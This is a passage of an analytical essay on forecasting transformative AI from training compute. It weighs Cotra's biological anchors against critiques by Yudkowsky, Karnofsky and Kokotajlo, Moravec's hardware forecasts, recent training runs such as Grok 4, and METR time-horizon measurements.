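The clearest published figures on how much compute reinforcement learning adds to pretraining come from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, mainly on problems whose answers a program could check. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved more than 70% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, up from 16% before this training. DeepSeek later reported that the training took about 101,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the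 time it had spent on pretraining, so the ability that text prediction had left out took relatively little compute to add.

Base models may already have some of the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning seems to add. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models solved at least as many problems when given a few hundred. This suggests that learning to predict text had already made the solutions possible, and that reinforcement learning mostly made the models find them reliably. The result probably overstates how much the base models could do, because a lucky guess among hundreds can inflate their scores, especially in mathematics, where a model can reach the right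 number by bad reasoning.

Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. If the two stages use equal compute, the total is twice that of pretraining alone, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check an answer in seconds. Running a laboratory or building a business gives feedback only after months, and it's often unclear which decision led to the result. If models can acquire those abilities from short exercises and text, the extra compute could stay close to the factor of two. But if they need many full-length attempts, each data point takes far more compute, and the estimate moves towards Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors, 1e34 and 1e38 FLOP.

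## Do brain figures predict anything about machines built differently?

Every correction to the lifetime anchor so far has started with the brain's computation and moved the total up or down. These corrections only make sense if the brain's computation is evidence about machines that work differently. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, denies that it is. He thinks forecasters should discard the figures, because correcting an irrelevant number doesn't make it relevant.

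### The twenty-watt objection

Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters, from Hans Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. His main example is energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should need about 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power, because we know how differently neurons and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use it.

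He also argues that AGI requires no fixed amount of compute, because the amount falls as people learn more about building minds. With 1960s knowledge and an unlimited computer, the quickest route might have been to rerun evolution, which he roughly puts at 1e43 operations. Searching by gradient descent takes far less compute. At the other extreme, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AGI on a home computer from 1995. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but they have no such graph for this knowledge or the compute it saves.

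Yudkowsky is confident that a machine could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can fit only about 100 sequential steps into a quick act of perception, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can do a billion sequential steps a second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one much more easily than the reverse. Synapses are also noisy, so a brain needs a lot of computation to calculate anything exactly.

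These are good reasons to think a mind could run on less compute, but they don't show that anyone will find such a design soon. Today's neural networks also do much of their work in parallel, so they use only part of a chip's advantage in serial speed.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. To show how much methods matter, Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past. If it had held since 2006, researchers with 2006 methods could have built a Go program of professional strength with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top players. He finds this hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers and had no standard way to turn extra compute into better results. The leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged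 the results of 107 separate models, since training one larger model wouldn't have helped.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong against using a brain figure as a best guess, but weaker as a case for ignoring brains altogether, because AI researchers don't work independently of biology. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply to the essay pointed out that deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain. If researchers borrow from the brain's design, their machines may have some of the same computational needs.

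### Bounding the answer

Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), says that most of Yudkowsky's objections are to an assumption Cotra didn't make. She described one route to transformative AI, which is to train a very large network by brute force. If that route works, developers will need at most the compute it takes, because they can switch to any cheaper route they find. In symbols, if C₁ is the compute for the brute-force route and C₂, C₃ and so on are the requirements of other routes, then:

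compute needed = min(C₁, C₂, C₃, ...) ≤ C₁

An unexpected new method can therefore lower the compute requirement but can't raise it. Cotra made this point in her own report, but still treated her estimates as roughly central because she thought other problems, such as a lack of suitable data, might push the true date later.

Karnofsky also answered Yudkowsky's 20-watt example. He would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI performance had improved steadily as computers used more energy for calculation, if AI had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thinks something like this does hold for computation. The case for the anchors therefore rests partly on an observed pattern, which Yudkowsky's comparison with energy leaves out.

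But C₁ is a limit only if the brute-force route can work. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design, trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design would probably be enough, given decades to improve the training. Developers have since built models far more capable than GPT-4, which counts against a hard ceiling at that level. But they also changed the methods, using much more reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs like DeepSeek-V3's, which use only part of the network for each token. Yudkowsky had given mixture-of-experts as an example of a change that would upset Cotra's calculation, although he didn't expect it to succeed. So he was right that developers would use compute differently, but probably too pessimistic about how far small changes to existing methods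 could go.

The brute-force route also needs suitable tasks to train on. Another commenter on Karnofsky's reply objected that GPT-3 had been a lucky case, because the web already held the text it needed, whereas nobody knew what data would teach a machine to do transformative work. Someone replied that a company spending $10 billion on compute for a training run could spend another $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals for five years to produce training material. That might work for professional skills that people can demonstrate or assess, but it wouldn't make a year-long experiment finish sooner.

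In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes much of the criticism. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way Cotra described, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He used her work mainly to judge which dates would surprise him, and gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

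If a high anchor is read as an upper limit on the compute AGI needs, it doesn't show that AGI is harder than the lifetime anchor suggests. If we knew only that 1e34 FLOP would be enough, the true requirement could still be 1e24. To argue that AGI is harder, someone has to show that approaches that need less compute fail.

### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, its efficiency and how poorly we understand it are "almost zero evidence" that AGI is a long way off, though people often infer this from them. Evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even when a crude one would be good enough for an engineer.

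Natural selection wouldn't have produced a simple network ten times the size of a brain and trained for ten times as long as a person, even if such a network would be enough for transformative AI. A brain that large would need ten times the energy and would make birth even more dangerous. A childhood that long would give an animal many more chances to die before it bred. Selection would instead have favoured instincts and specialised circuits that provided the same abilities with less tissue and experience. Human brains would therefore look much as they do now, whether or not a simple design could do the same work.

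Bayes' theorem shows how little the brain's complexity should change anyone's mind:

new odds = old odds × P(complex brain if AGI is easy) / P(complex brain if AGI is hard)

If these probabilities are 95% and 99%, someone who began with a 50% chance that AGI is easy should lower it only to 49%. The numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever the two probabilities are close.

Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's inherited structure may have nothing to do with ability. A capable animal with no inborn drives wouldn't eat or mate, so evolution had to build those drives in. A developer also has to give a machine suitable goals, but has no reason to copy the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce.

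Kokotajlo compares the brain with birds. In the late nineteenth century, nobody fully understood how buzzards soared without flapping or how birds kept control in the air. Engineers built aeroplanes anyway, and planes still use more energy than birds do. Kokotajlo guessed that the main requirement had been an engine with enough power for its weight. When he and an assistant collected the figures, they found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for weight. He suggests that training a brain-sized network for a human lifetime may be a similar milestone for AI, and that a few more years of work would be needed after it.

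Kokotajlo calls the analogy weak evidence. It's one case, and people choosing an analogy in hindsight can pick an invention in which one quantity turned out to matter most. He guessed about engines before he had the data, which helps a little. The milestone is also less clear for AI than for flight. Several training runs have used more than 1e24 FLOP, but their networks had far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

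By the same reasoning, the fact that people have evolved learning biases is not much evidence that a machine needs them. Kokotajlo says that anyone arguing from such a feature must show that it is necessary for transformative AI and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough compute. He thinks data efficiency is one of the better candidates. A machine that learned slowly while running a company would make expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough. He didn't accept this argument when he sketched it, but it's harder to dismiss than an appeal to the brain's complexity, because researchers can measure how much data machines need.

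### What Moravec predicted

Moravec's best-known brain-based forecast, in *Mind Children* (1988), is old enough to compare with what happened. He estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job, scaled this up to the whole brain and got 1e13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The hardware forecast was good, but it underestimated cheap machines. The PlayStation 5, a games console that sold for $500 in 2020, can do about 1e13 FLOP/s.

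People disagree about when Moravec expected the AI itself to arrive. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010, the date predicted for the supercomputer. One commenter on the essay read the book as predicting major effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Another quoted the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" from page 68, which gives 2028. Karnofsky's reply uses 2010 to 2020.

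Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. His estimate for the brain had risen by then. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* puts the retina's work at 1e9 instructions per second and the brain's at 100,000 times as much, or 1e14. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from 2022, does about 8e13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so this forecast was close too. As one commenter pointed out, Moravec treated such hardware as what researchers needed to get started and didn't commit to how long the rest would take.

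If Moravec meant 2010, he was wrong to think that hardware as fast as a brain would be nearly enough, which would support Cotra's decision to estimate training compute instead. If he meant 2028, it is too early to judge the forecast. Karnofsky considers even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive, given that Moravec made it in 1988 about a technology nobody knew how to build.

But an accurate date is poor evidence for the brain figure behind it. When available compute doubles every year, a forecaster who underestimates the requirement a thousandfold gets the date wrong by only ten years. Two other forecasters of the period gave dates that were not far apart, even though brain figures varied widely. Bostrom (1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* to argue for superhuman AI by about 2033. Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2e16 operations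 per second, 2,000 times Moravec's first figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. The RTX 4090 is about 240 times slower than that, though it's faster at less precise arithmetic.

### What firms could already afford in 2020

Training runs test the anchors more directly than dates do. Cotra made a simple test of this kind for the lifetime anchor in 2020. Her original distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, a firm would probably have built a transformative system already. She therefore removed about 30% of the distribution, all from the low end, which raised the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

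With the lowest 30% gone, the new median is the old 65th percentile, because half of the remaining 70% lies below it. If the original distribution had been a symmetrical bell curve with the same standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, Cotra would have removed everything below about 2e24 FLOP. At her optimistic price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that much compute would have cost $24 million. The real distribution wasn't symmetrical, so this is only a rough guide to what she ruled out.

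The premise was doubtful in 2020. Many companies could have spent $24 million on a training run, but hardly anyone had tried. AlphaStar's run had used only about a twentieth as much compute. A company would also have needed a design that could use the compute and a reason to expect the money wouldn't be wasted. If AGI takes 1e24 FLOP with a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, as Byrnes suggests it might, then the absence of AGI in 2020 shows only that nobody had discovered the algorithm.

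The same test is much more informative today, because companies have done far larger runs and compete intensely to build the most capable system. It still can't rule out that they have all missed an algorithm that needs little compute.

### Training runs since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2e25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5e26 to train Grok 4. Grok 4's training run was therefore about 500 times the raw lifetime anchor. Later runs may have been much larger, but developers of the leading closed models of 2026 generally don't publish their training compute, and reliable public estimates are lacking.

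Grok 4's total already lies close to Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor, 1e27 FLOP. But her medians assume 2020 algorithms, and a FLOP in 2025 achieved more than one in 2020. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the equivalent amount of 2020 compute is:

2020 equivalent = actual compute × g^(years since 2020)

For Grok 4, threefold gains a year over five years multiply the total by 3⁵ = 243, and sixfold gains a year multiply it by 6⁵ = 7,776. The table also includes Cotra's own assumption, which comes to about 1.3-fold a year.

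| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of raw lifetime anchor | 2020 equivalent at 1.3-fold a year | At threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 | 3e23 | 3e23 | 3e23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2e25 | 20 | 4e25 | 5e26 | 4e27 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 500 | 2e27 | 1.2e29 | 4e30 |

At the threefold rate, Grok 4's training was equivalent to 12 times Cotra's updated lifetime median of 1e28, but only about an eightieth of her short-horizon median of 1e31. At the sixfold rate, it was equivalent to two fifths of the short-horizon median. At both rates, it was thousands of times smaller than the medium-horizon median of 3e34 and many millions of times smaller than the long-horizon median.

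This lets us repeat Cotra's test. If we again treat her original lifetime distribution as a symmetrical bell curve, about two thirds of it lies below 1.2e29 FLOP and about three quarters below 4e30. If xAI or a rival would have built AGI with that much compute had it been enough, we can now rule out most of the lifetime distribution. The rest overlaps heavily with the short-horizon anchor. The raw figure of 1e24 looks clearly too low for the methods companies have used, though not necessarily for every possible method.

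### How far to trust the conversion

Changing the yearly gain from 1.3-fold to sixfold changes Grok 4's 2020 equivalent by a factor of about 2,000. Even a well-measured rate would apply only to the task that researchers measured. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, the writer Scott Alexander notes that measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Progress is slower on easy tasks because researchers have already found most of the improvements.

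A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described an experiment on chess programs in which the compute saved by better algorithms depended heavily on the level of play to be matched. Modern software needed only about one-fiftieth of the compute used by the 1995 computer championship winner to match it, but no practical amount of compute would have brought the old software up to the level of a 2015 program.

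Language models have a similar problem. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest using about 20 training tokens per parameter. A run of 1.2e29 FLOP would then need about 3e13 parameters and 6e14 tokens, which is more than 40 times DeepSeek-V3's training text. Developers in 2020 couldn't have collected that much good text, whatever their budget. The converted figure is therefore best understood as a position on Cotra's scale rather than a run that could have produced Grok 4 with old methods.

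In another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy asked what an equivalent in 2020 FLOP means if the old algorithms would stop improving first. Kokotajlo replied that 1e35 FLOP would probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and that Cotra put the chance at 50%. On that view, the quantity is meaningful because 2020 methods could in principle produce transformative AI. If they couldn't, Cotra's medians and the converted totals would lose most of their meaning, and the only solid comparison left would be with the FLOP developers actually used.

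### Cotra's forecast six years on

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of compute prices, spending and algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on her report, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040, partly because she thought it more likely than before that training on short-horizon tasks would be enough, which lowered her estimate of the compute required.

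In his retrospective, Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to underestimating algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. The model assumed that effective compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by its efficiency, would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. The forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close, but algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold.

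Cotra had based her rate mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that a 2019 network needed 1/44 of the training compute that AlexNet, a 2012 network, had needed to reach the same accuracy, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because nobody could optimise directly for a transformative task that no machine could yet do. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist complained at the time that such an elaborate model depended on a few weakly supported numbers.

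When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's method was largely sound. The change shows that the later date came mostly from the growth rates, but it doesn't confirm the anchors, because the 2030 date is also only a forecast.

Even an AGI in 2030 would be weak evidence for any particular anchor. If compute grew 10.7-fold a year from Grok 4's 1.2e29 FLOP in 2025, it would reach the short-horizon median in about two years, the medium-horizon median in about five and the long-horizon median in about nine. Medians seven orders of magnitude apart would therefore be reached within about seven years of each other. Growth would probably slow, since companies can't multiply their spending every year indefinitely, and the dates would then spread further apart.

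### What the strongest systems can do

The abilities of current models are better evidence about the anchors than the dates are. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, according to METR's January 2026 figures. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

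Cotra's effective horizon length describes the feedback a model needs while it trains, whereas METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Alexander mixes up these two meanings of "horizon" when he argues that models have passed the level of tasks lasting seconds without becoming AGI, and that this rules out the anchor based on a horizon of seconds. A model could train on feedback that arrives every fraction of a second and still learn to do a day's work.

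Something close to this seems to have happened. Next-token prediction gives feedback about every quarter of a second of reading, and a 16-hour task is more than 200,000 times as long. Models also go through reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so short feedback doesn't explain all of their progress. But if longer tasks had always required training with equally long feedback, models should have needed far more compute to reach their current abilities. METR's results therefore favour the lower anchors over the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

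These results don't show that the lower anchors are enough for AGI. METR's tasks mostly involve software, where a program can often check the result, and each task includes the information needed to complete it. A 50% success rate is also well below what an employer would expect. A person in a new job has to work out what matters, deal with colleagues and keep learning for months, and tests like these provide little evidence about whether a model can do that. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could greatly speed up its own development. He adds that METR's measurements don't translate directly to real work.

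The training compute behind Claude Mythos Preview isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can place METR's result exactly on Cotra's scale. But suppose Anthropic used 5e27 FLOP, ten times as much as xAI used for Grok 4. Six years of threefold annual gains would make this equivalent to about 4e30 FLOP in 2020 terms, and sixfold annual gains would make it 2e32. Even the higher figure is less than a hundredth of the medium-horizon median.
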